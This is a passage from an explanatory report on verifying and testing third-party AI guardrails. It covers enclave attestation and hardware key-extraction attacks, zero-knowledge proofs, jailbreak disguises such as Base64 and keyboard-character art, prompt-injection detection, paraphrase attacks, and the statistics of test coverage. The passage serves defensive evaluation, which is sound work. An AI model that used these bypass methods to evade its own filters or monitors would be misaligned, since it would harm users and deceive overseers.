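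For the company worried about chemical weapons, a proof like this could show that the tested filter checked a particular reply. It would also expose a later swap, because the new program would have a different measurement. A legitimate update would change the measurement too, so someone would have to test the new version before users accepted it.

One of the prototype's narrower gaps is that the filter's model ran outside the enclave, where the wrapper reached it through a commercial service. The proof covers the call and what the wrapper did with the verdict, but the user has to trust the service to run the right model. Any company that rents its filter as a cloud service would have the same problem.

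The team's public demonstration was a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. Its attestation covered the reply but not the question, so a deployer could take an attested "Yes, that is safe" from one conversation and present it in another. Users also had to ask for the full attestation. Unless they reject every reply without one, a deployer can run a second, unguarded agent that never provides one.

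An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might tamper with the guardrail there. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the deployer load only text prompts, which cannot run as programs.

Most vendors would not want to publish their filter's code, and without it users cannot work out the correct measurement. An outside firm could read the code in confidence, build the program, test it and publish the measurement that users should expect. Users would then have to trust the firm as well as the hardware.

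*KNOX* (Duddu and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to an agent's actions by attaching a signed policy to each task, listing the tools and system calls that the agent may use. Before each action, a monitor compares it with the policy and records the verdict for regulators to check. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time. KNOX checks tool use against an exact list, but it uses a language model to judge compliance with privacy law. The attestation identifies that model but doesn't make its judgments more accurate.

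### Can the hardware be trusted?

All these attestations depend on a signing key staying secret, because someone with the key could sign a false statement about which guardrail ran. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke enclaves by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the team extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. The attack worked on Intel and AMD processors, and the stolen keys also undermined Nvidia's protection for its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models.

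In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix, because it treats physical attacks as outside what the product protects against. Intel (2025) took the same position. Ruling out physical attacks may be acceptable when an independent cloud company owns the machine, but it is a poor assumption when the deployer does, because the deployer is the party under suspicion and can open the machine. An outside firm should therefore ask who has physical access to the server.

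Some risk remains even when the machine is rented. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server chips.

### Attesting a test result

Proof-of-Guardrail shows which filter ran but not how well it performs. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that also attests the test result, without revealing the model or the test questions.

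The provider sends an encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model and the test. When the model is deployed, another enclave checks the model's hash against the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply then comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the score and the user's prompt. The team designed this for AI models, but a vendor's secret filter could go through the same steps.

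The prototype was slow because its enclave could not use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on a GPU. At the published prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The paper's headline multiple of 21.7 is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of about 1–3% on well-configured machines and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, but Cai and colleagues had found a similar loss (2.9%) on an older Nvidia chip under heavy load. The slowdown is no longer a good reason for a large provider to refuse attestation.

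Schnabl and colleagues' method still requires users to trust the hardware's maker. They suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware, so that each user can choose which attestation to believe. But a breach of any one enclave could then leak the model and the test. Attestation also cannot fix a weak test, since a filter could earn an authentic high score on easy questions.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

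A zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptography instead of trust in a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each output, showing that the committed model produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof, usually within seconds.

Producing the proof is the slow step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that one system takes nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a 2,048-token prompt. The method suits guardrails better than chat models, because many guardrails are small and a traditional classifier needs only one pass to reach a verdict. Another system the paper reviews proves a pass of GPT-2, a small language model, in 21.8 seconds on a server without a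 GPU. That would be too slow to do before every reply, but a firm could demand proofs afterwards for a random sample of replies.

Proofs are getting faster. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than the system that took 15 minutes, partly because it uses a faster GPU, but it does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks a path through the network instead of the whole computation. This cuts the time from 388 seconds to milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, but each proof must include some of the weights.

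*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes proofs for commercial services that keep their models and instructions secret. The first version does not cover separate classifiers, so it would not reveal a missing guardrail. By default it also tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, so it could miss a skipped classifier, which usually accounts for much less than half. Song notes that a provider could give the classifier its own commitment, which would solve both problems. The proof would also have to cover the step where the classifier's verdict determines what the user sees. Otherwise a deployer could run the classifier, prove that it ran, and send the blocked reply anyway.

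### What the large providers offer

Ansari checked the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS's Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. All four offered filters and logs, but none offered a proof that a filter had run.

| Evidence | Offered on 22 May 2026 | Ansari's estimate of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Request tracing and audit logs | All four | In use |
| Evaluation reports | OpenAI, Google and AWS, all unsigned | In use |
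| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Anthropic and Google | In use |
| Attestation of the model's work | None through the model service; Google and AWS rent out enclaves | 2–3 years |
| Hardware certificate for each output | None | 5–10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof | None | 5–10 years |

The signatures from Anthropic and Google let each provider confirm that it generated the reasoning or tool call passed back to it, but they do not show a third party which filter ran. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026.

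Ansari also rated how well each method works against dishonest deployers with different resources. Output filters were adequate only against the least capable, since a better-resourced deployer can run the model itself and switch the filter off. Attestation would be adequate against a moderately capable deployer if providers offered it, but no method was adequate against a state. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods for readiness and agreed exactly on five. The estimate for zero-knowledge proofs may be too cautious, given how much faster *Sable* was two months later.

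For now, a deployer that wants to give its users this kind of proof has to build the system itself on rented enclaves. If its filter runs only in the vendor's cloud, users also have to trust the vendor to run the right model.

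## How would a developer test a guardrail it did not design?

An attestation can prove that a particular filter checked a reply, but the company also needs to know how often that filter is wrong. The company did not design the filter and has probably never seen its training data, so it has to find the weak spots by testing. The vendor will have its own test results, but it did not choose its test cases with this company's policy or users in mind.

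### A test plan in five steps

The AI Security Institute wrote its five steps for the developers of leading AI models, but they also suit a company that has bought a filter. The plan for the chemical-weapons filter might run as follows.

1. State the requirement. The company's specification already does this, with limits of 1% on missed requests, 0.5% on wrongly blocked ones and one in 20 on successful testers. The limit on testers applies to the whole assistant, so the company should write down which numbers the filter has to meet on its own.

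2. Describe the safeguards. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a user from getting harmful material out of the system, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether. In the example, the filter and the model's refusals are system safeguards, and the rule that closes an account after five flagged requests is an access safeguard. Maintenance safeguards keep the rest working, such as the employee who reviews reports of missed requests. Writing out the list exposes dependencies. The account rule, for instance, does nothing about an attacker whose requests the filter never flags.

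3. Gather evidence. The institute suggests red-teaming, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks that use AI. The company would run a labelled test set through the filter, give each hired tester 40 hours to beat the assistant, and have a program reword blocked requests until one gets through. Testers should attack the safeguards one at a time as well as together, since an attack that fails against all of them may not reveal which one stopped it.

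4. Plan the next test. New jailbreaks appear and vendors update their filters. The company might rerun the test set every month and after each update, and repeat the red-teaming twice a year.

5. Decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The company explains in writing why the results and the retesting plan meet the requirement, and gives the document to outsiders to criticise. The institute also suggests publishing a version, with sensitive details removed if necessary. If the filter missed 3% of forbidden requests, the company might still argue that the model's refusals make up for it, but it could not report that the filter had passed.

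The plan has no pass mark, so a company that sets itself an easy requirement can follow all five steps and still end up with a weak filter. The research centre GovAI argues more broadly in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. GovAI wants AI companies to report results on shared benchmarks, with a score for each category of biological risk and a false-positive rate on harmless prompts. It also outlines preliminary "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of evidence to grade safeguards against a given type of attacker.

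### Building the test set

A test set is a list of requests, sometimes with answers, each labelled with the correct verdict. General-purpose sets exist, but they contain little on any one danger. BELLS-O, the comparison of 33 filters by Waibl and colleagues, has 1,100 harmful requests in 11 categories, but only 100 of them concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats combined. The company would need several hundred on chemical weapons alone, divided into groups such as production, obtaining ingredients and dispersal.

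Each group needs its own score because an average can hide poor results in one of them. In BELLS-O, OpenAI's free moderation filter caught 95% of requests about physical harm but only 38% of those about scams and other manipulation. Microsoft's Azure text filter, which the team could run only once, caught 90% of hate speech but 7% of requests about hacking. This gap suggests that Microsoft built the filter for a different list of harms. *GuardSet-X* (2025) found similarly uneven results across 19 guardrail models. Newer models in that benchmark covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on the common ones, so an upgrade can make a filter worse for a particular customer.

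Some of the forbidden requests should be clear and others borderline. Clear cases show whether the filter works at all. A borderline case might be a question about why a historical gas attack killed fewer people than its planners intended, which could come from a historian or from someone planning a deadlier attack. The company should score borderline cases separately so that it can tell disagreements about the policy from faults in the filter.

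The harmless test requests need as much thought as the harmful ones. Almost any filter will let through a request for a cake recipe, but it is more likely to block a farmer who asks about pesticide poisoning or a student writing about the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 filters on 300 requests chosen to be unmistakably harmless, and 19 of the filters blocked fewer than 1% of them. The researchers expect filters to block borderline requests more often, but did not measure how much more often.

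The company should also test the guardrail in every language its users write in, and in a few they don't, since an attacker can use a translation program. BELLS-O's plain requests are almost all in English, but its jailbreak set includes harmful requests translated into less widely used languages. The median filter caught 74% of those, while PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught only 17%.

The company should also write many of the requests itself. All 24 filters in BELLS-O's main test caught a larger share of the requests from public datasets than of those the researchers wrote by hand. PolyGuard-Qwen caught 98.6% of the public requests and 84.8% of the researchers' own, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 80.6% and 52.0%. Developers may have trained their filters on the public requests, or the researchers may have written harder ones. Either way, testing on public requests alone would have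 made every filter look better. The company should keep some of its own requests secret from the vendor so it can reuse them after the next update.

Finally, the company has to test both the filter alone and the assistant with the filter fitted. Suppose it sends 1,000 forbidden requests. The filter misses 30, the model refuses 26 of those, and four harmful answers reach the user. The filter's miss rate is 3%, so it fails its 1% limit, even though the assistant lets through only 0.4%. Testing only the assistant would not show how much its result depended on the model's refusals, which may change with the next model. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), which describes a project on biological evaluations, also distinguishes between tests of a model, of a configured system and of a set of safeguards, which can support different conclusions. GovAI adds that one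 model may have different safeguards on different platforms and for different customers, so companies should report a result for each major version of the service.

### What BELLS-O measured

BELLS-O is the broadest published comparison of guardrails by people who don't sell them. It compares specialised filters with general chat models. The UK's AI Security Institute funded it with a grant.

The researchers tested input and output filters on separate data. For input filters, they collected 1,400 requests. In most harm categories, 30 were handwritten, 40 came from existing datasets and 30 came from an AI model, and two of the researchers approved every request. For output filters, they paired 1,300 requests with answers. The harmful answers came from an uncensored model that they had told to play an evil character. Nobody checked whether those answers were factually correct, so a filter could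 score well even if it couldn't tell working instructions from nonsense.

To test for jailbreaks, they disguised 720 requests with 13 techniques, including codes, role-play, and pictures made of keyboard characters. A second tool could combine several tricks in one prompt, and two public collections brought the total to 19,049 prompts. They used two more public sets to test for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will process, hoping the system will follow them.

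The table lists the specialised filter with the highest detection rate for each task, along with some general models for comparison. For prompt injection, it also includes PIGuard, which detected slightly fewer injections than the top filter but raised far fewer false alarms.

| Task | Filter | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per check | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
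| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Harmful requests | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| Harmful answers | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| Harmful answers | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
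| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $0.14 |

Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests, so it missed about one in 20, five times what the company's specification allows. But the company only cares about one danger, and Qwen3Guard caught all 100 of the requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. On the same 100, Llama Guard 4 caught 77% and Google's small ShieldGemma caught 58%. That makes Qwen3Guard a good candidate, though 100 requests are too few to demonstrate a 1% miss rate, and 300 harmless ones are too few to demonstrate a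 0.5% false-alarm rate.

The company has to test the guardrail in the setting it will use, because the setting affects the detection rate. Qwen3Guard can label a request "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and the 94.9% detection rate counts controversial requests as flagged. If a customer let those requests through, the rate would fall to 82.3%.

Speed is a stronger reason than cost to choose a specialised filter. At ten million checks a year, GPT-5.2 would cost about $9,500 as an output filter and Qwen3Guard about $860, and a company with that much traffic could afford either. But GPT-5.2 would delay every answer by about a second. The published costs for filters on rented hardware are higher than a busy service would pay, because the researchers sent one request at a time. When they processed requests in large batches on a cheaper chip, the cost fell by a median factor of 26.

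Waibl and colleagues report the four measures separately. *CircleGuardBench*, another comparison, combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attack into one score. A single score is convenient for ranking guardrails, but not for a company with a fixed limit on false positives.

### Why the leaders differ by task

Specialised filters do well on plain harmful requests because these resemble their training examples. Hate speech and questions about making weapons fall into fairly stable categories, and a small model can learn to recognise them. The best general models were about as accurate on these requests, but slower.

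Disguised requests are harder because the same disguise can carry a harmful request or a harmless one. BELLS-O labels a prompt by what the user wants, so a harmless question inside a jailbreak template counts as harmless. Specialised detectors often respond to the template instead. PIGuard, for example, flagged 100% of both harmful and harmless requests buried in computer-style markup. With codes such as Base64, it flagged 80% of the harmful requests and 79% of the harmless ones. But it caught only 6% of plainly worded harmful questions placed at the end of a list of innocent questions and answers, presumably because nothing looked like an attack.

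GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the harmful requests in code and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it was evidently responding to the hidden request. It failed when it could not read the text, catching only 12% of harmful requests drawn with keyboard characters. Of the 19 filters, 17 caught fewer than half of these.

Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-positive rate therefore describes harmless requests in jailbreak form, which few ordinary users send. Some companies might want to block these requests anyway, because they think someone who puts a harmless request in a jailbreak is probably testing the defences. Those companies would consider many of Lakera's false positives correct. The average is also rough, because a third of it comes from prompts that all disguise the same harmless sentence. Lakera's rate on plain harmless requests was 20.3%, which is easier to interpret and still about 40 times the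 company's limit.

The general models' weaker results on prompt injection may be due more to the question they were asked than to the models themselves. The researchers asked them whether a text was harmful, but a planted instruction, such as a line telling the system to ignore its task and write a poem, can be an attack without being harmful in itself. Many injections in one of the two datasets were of this mild sort, and there GPT-5.2 caught 37% and PIGuard 85%. In the other dataset, GPT-5.2 caught 96% and PIGuard 99%. Asking whether the text contained an injection might have closed much of the gap.

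A general model's accuracy as a filter depends on how its instruction is worded. BELLS-O tested a one-line instruction and two longer ones on the plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 74.5% with the short instruction to 84.5% with either longer one, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with one and 89.8% with the other. The main test used the short instruction for every model, so it understates what Claude could do. A company that uses a chat model as its filter has to test the exact instruction it plans to use.

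A bigger or newer model does not reliably catch more jailbreaks. In most of the pairs the researchers compared, the larger or newer model raised fewer false alarms, but it often caught fewer attacks too. For example, GPT-5.4 had a lower false-positive rate than GPT-5.2 (12.5% against 15.9%) but also a lower detection rate (86.4% against 90.5%). The newest model in the comparison dates from March 2026, so the ranking of general models is probably already out of date.

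### When the test data favours a filter

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B, a small general model from the French company Mistral, came first by a wide margin, with a detection rate of about 97%. The researchers were suspicious because they had generated about a third of the harmful requests with another Mistral model. Text written by a model contains statistical patterns, and a related model may respond to those patterns as well as to the harmful meaning.

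To remove the habits, the team had the Mistral model rewrite about 7,000 human-written prompts in three styles each. They then trained a model from a different family to turn the rewrites back into something like the originals, and ran the generated test requests through it. Ministral's score fell three points to about 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. This is good evidence that the original wording had favoured Ministral, since harder wording would have lowered the other filters' scores too. The team changed only 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests, so the three-point overall fall means that Ministral lost roughly 9 points on those 380.

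The rewriting may not have removed every trace. The team had no human-written answers for comparison, so it assumed that a similar rewriting step had worked on the generated answers. Ministral has the highest detection rate on those answers, but its lead over four other filters is too small to be reliable.

The same data may contain a second case. Waibl and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to choose the best of the generated requests, and the two Claude models in the main test then did 20 and 12 points better on generated requests than on the others. For most filters, the gap was under 5 points. The researchers say they cannot rule out that Claude selected requests that are easy for Claude models.

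The company's simplest precaution is to ask the vendor which models produced the filter's training data and to avoid those model families when generating, selecting or rewording test cases. It should also compare the filter's scores on human-written and generated requests. A large gap is a reason to put more trust in the scores on human-written requests, though it doesn't prove contamination.

### When the measurement itself changes the score

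Testing software has to turn each filter's reply into a verdict, and small choices in how it does this can change a score by more than the difference between two products. When the researchers repeated the main tests after about six months, the filter ThinkGuard scored 9 points higher on requests, mostly because they had changed how their software interpreted replies. ShieldGemma's score fell by more than 6 points after they fixed a setting that controls randomness.

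A filter can also fail to return a verdict. The general model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on about a fifth of the plain requests, and the researchers left those requests out of its score. Leaving them out is fair for comparing judgement, but a company has to know whether its assistant blocks or allows a request when the filter gives no usable verdict. If the assistant allows it, every forbidden request without a verdict counts as a miss.

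Most filters scored within two points of their earlier result. Some of the larger changes seemed to come from the providers. Lakera Guard caught 7.8 points more of the harmful answers, but its false-positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. The researchers attributed this to an update. GPT-5.2 caught 4.3 points fewer of the harmful requests, even though the researchers had asked for the same dated version, and they could not find out why. Specifying a version in a contract therefore does not remove the need to retest.

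### What the benchmark leaves out

BELLS-O tests a filter on a single request, or a single request and its answer. But a user of a chat assistant can spread a dangerous question over twenty messages that each look like ordinary chemistry. The scores don't apply to that case, so the company would have to write whole conversations and check whether the filter considers earlier messages.

The benchmark also excludes agent tasks, where a filter has to judge a tool call or a step in a longer task. Its jailbreaks are fixed in advance and don't include attacks that a program optimises against a particular model, so a score is weak evidence of how well the filter would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

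BELLS-O also lacks real traffic. Its plain requests are mostly short and direct, whereas real users make spelling mistakes, paste in long documents and mention weapons while discussing video games. The company can test the filter on real traffic itself by running it for a few weeks without letting it block anything, then having people label a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. If the assistant has no other protection, the company should run this trial with staff or trusted customers.

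BELLS-O compares filters that a company can buy or download, so it leaves out some important guardrails. Anthropic, for example, builds classifiers around its own models and doesn't sell them separately, so the researchers could not include them in the test. BELLS-O is therefore not a guide to the defences of the leading AI laboratories.

### Tests that vendors run or pay for

A vendor can bias a comparison without falsifying anything, by choosing the test cases, the competing products, the threshold or which results to publish. Guardrails AI sells filters and also publishes the *AI Guardrails Index*, which compares filters in six categories. According to Waibl and colleagues, the index covers 24 systems and puts the company's own products at the top of most categories.

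For content moderation, the index gives Guardrails AI a score of 0.718, Google 0.596 and Microsoft 0.512. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and each score is the filter's maximum F1, taken at the threshold that works best on that data. A customer who keeps the default threshold may get a lower score. Guardrails AI's false-positive rate of 3.4%, which the company calls low, is nearly seven times what the chemical-weapons specification allows.

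The company publishes its datasets, which counts in its favour because a sceptic can rerun the tests. But rerunning them can't correct for the company's choice of cases. A vendor that collects test data for the problems it has worked on will tend to do well on that data, even if it is trying to be fair.

A developer that pays an outside laboratory to run the test gives up some of these choices. F5, a US company that sells security products, hired SecureIQLab to attack its AI Guardrails product with 19,679 test cases in ten categories. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. It advertises an overall security score of 98.36%, and its summary page gives results for five of the ten categories, from 95.7% to 99.7%.

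That page doesn't list a false-positive rate. Lakera Guard's results show that a high detection rate can come with many false alarms. F5's filter may well produce few false alarms, but a buyer can't tell from the advertised figures. F5 also chose to commission the test and publicise the result, and buyers seldom hear about tests that went badly.

A result used for publicity can still be correct, however. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* cites a benchmark to promote the company's Granite Guardian filters. The promotion was selective, but a version of Granite Guardian also did well in BELLS-O, where IBM had no role. It caught 93.1% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, close behind the leader.

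NSS Labs, a firm that tests security products, has published a two-part white paper with contributors from F5, AWS and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. The second part, *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, hosted by F5, contains questions for buyers and no product scores, so it can't exaggerate how well a product works, but commercial interest is more likely to affect its advice. The paper concentrates on controls outside the model, which the three companies sell, and recommends independent testing, which NSS Labs offers. In *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, Knowles (2026) reports the paper's argument that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, a claim that would help to sell both the controls and the testing.

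F5 says in *Setting the standard* that the work is "Not a vendor pitch", although its copy of the second part carries advertisements for the SecureIQLab result. Many of the paper's questions are still good, such as whether a filter lets requests through when a check times out, whether it stays accurate under heavy load, and whether the vendor can demonstrate it on the buyer's own system. The paper also calls for vendors to disclose false-positive trade-offs, which F5's summary page does not do. But it sets few numerical limits. Almost any vendor could claim "minimal latency" or "high accuracy", so the company would have to supply limits like those in its own specification.

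A company should secure testing rights, and enough capacity to use them, before it buys a guardrail. NSS Labs tells buyers to negotiate the right to run their own red-team exercises and automated attempts to bypass the guardrail, and to treat a vendor's resistance as a warning sign. Waibl and colleagues could not get access to two commercial guardrails, and some vendors' free allowances were too small for a single pass through the test set.

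## How much does a clean test result show?

Suppose an outside firm sends 100 forbidden requests to the chemical-weapons filter, and the filter blocks all of them. A filter that misses 3% of such requests would still block all 100 about one time in 20, so the firm can't yet say that this filter meets the company's 1% limit.

### The rule of three

If the true miss rate is *p*, the filter blocks any one case with probability 1 − *p*, and it blocks *n* independent cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

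(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. After 100 such operations, the risk of death could still be 3%.

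To show a miss rate below 1%, the firm needs 299 test cases with no misses, and to show a rate below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. To show that a filter meets the 0.5% limit on false positives, it needs about 600 harmless requests with none blocked. Waibl and colleagues used 300. Several filters blocked none of them, but the 95% interval for those filters' false positive rate still runs up to 1.3%.

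The rule also applies to the specification's limit on attackers, which allows at most one tester in 20 to succeed. Each tester counts as one case, so the firm needs 59 testers who all fail. If it hires ten and they all fail, the testers' true success rate could still be 26%.

A filter can be good enough and still fail a test this strict. A filter that misses only 0.5% of forbidden requests, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a miss 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates some misses is fairer. With 2,000 cases and up to 12 misses allowed, the same filter would pass about 79% of the time, while one that misses 1% would pass less than 5% of the time.

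The 95% describes the test, not the particular filter. A filter at the limit would produce a clean result at most one time in 20. If a company screens 20 filters that all miss exactly 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean result on 299 cases. The company might well buy that filter, so it should test it again on new cases.

The upper limit is also not a best estimate of the miss rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. For example, if a filter missed nothing in 100 test cases, a company that took the 3% upper limit as its miss rate might replace it with a filter that missed 2.5% of a much larger test, even though the first filter could be the better one.

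### A hundred tries

The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success. If the filter misses 1% of forbidden requests, the probability that at least one of 100 independent tries gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 299 tries, it is 95%. A tester would need the same number of cases, all clean, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Real tries aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the company. A traditional classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked request. If 1% of wordings always get through and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen wording 100 times succeeds 1% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 independent tries. The company also closes an account after five flagged requests. Five independent tries have a 4.9% chance of success, but an attacker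 with 20 accounts still gets 100 tries.

On the other hand, an attacker can change the wording, and even small changes can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who finds a wording like that can reuse it or share it, so the next success takes far fewer than 100 tries.

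Chat models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models with no filter. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. In the company's assistant, someone whose request gets past the input filter once may therefore get a harmful answer by repeating it, and the output filter has to judge a new text each time.

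Testers should therefore run important cases more than once. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging a request by a single answer gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 answers about 7.5% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) argues that testing with very few samples systematically underestimates the risk. That claim is too strong for the average failure rate, which testers can estimate without bias from one random answer to each of many requests. But single answers don't show which requests fail one time in 50, and an attacker would repeat those requests.

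### Ninety-nine catches and 5,000 false alarms

Suppose the assistant grows to a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The filter detects 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900. It catches 99 harmful requests and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more flags than the harmful requests do, though the filter is no less accurate than before.

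If people check every flag and each check takes three minutes, the company needs 32 reviewers working eight hours a day. They will see about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. A reviewer who dismissed everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so the company can't judge its reviewers by their accuracy. It could instead add known harmful requests to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

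Reducing false alarms would help the reviewers much more than improving detection. Perfect detection would add one catch a day, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false alarms a day and make about 17% of flags correct. A score of zero false positives on 300 requests therefore offers limited reassurance. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.3%, which would give the reviewers between zero and 13,000 false alarms a day.

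The company can measure the filter's false-positive rate from a day of real traffic without labelling anything, because almost every request is harmless and so the share flagged is very close to that rate. Misses are much harder to find. In this example, the filter lets through one harmful request a day among roughly 995,000 unflagged ones. A team that read 1,000 random unflagged requests every day would take nearly three years, on average, to find a harmful one. The company therefore has to estimate the miss rate from requests that people write for the test.

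### When the bound is wrong

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. If the firm writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 cases. But if the filter treats all ten versions of a request alike, the firm effectively has only 30, and a clean result only shows a miss rate below about 10%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, shows how much the counting matters. Its evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. Counting the same data once per component per test condition would give 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper sensibly bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

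Graders can also miss failures. When the firm tests the whole assistant, they have to decide whether each answer would help someone make a weapon. If they notice only half of the harmful answers, 300 apparently clean cases show a failure rate below 2%, not below 1%. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers and another failed to refuse in 14.1%, so how they compared depended on whether the graders counted such answers as failures.

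The test cases also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a program's reliability in one setting doesn't predict its reliability in another. A clean result on short English questions gives no bound on the failure rate in long conversations in Portuguese, however many questions the firm asks.

A clean result shows less if the vendor has repaired the filter using the same test cases. Suppose the filter misses three of 300 cases, the vendor retrains it on those three, and it then passes all 300. The rule of three no longer applies, because the vendor has fitted the filter to the test. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce new faults, so the evidence from before the repair doesn't carry over in full. The firm needs another 300 cases that the vendor has never seen.

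### Can anyone test for one miss in a million?

Engineers debated this question about aircraft software decades ago. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run a single copy for more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

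Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what the tester believed beforehand. They showed that if a tester starts with no useful knowledge and a program runs for *t* hours without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for another *t* failure-free hours. To be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand, the tester essentially has to have believed the program was that reliable before the test. Other evidence, such as a simple design or a good record with similar products, helps only modestly.

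The argument only partly applies to guardrails. Aircraft software has to run for the whole flight, but a filter can judge a request in a fraction of a second. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs and can be tested quickly. They add that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than running the program, and for a guardrail this checking takes most of the time. The table uses the speed that Waibl and colleagues measured for Qwen3Guard and assumes that two chemists spend two minutes each on every case.

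| Miss rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time to run them one by one | Chemists' time |
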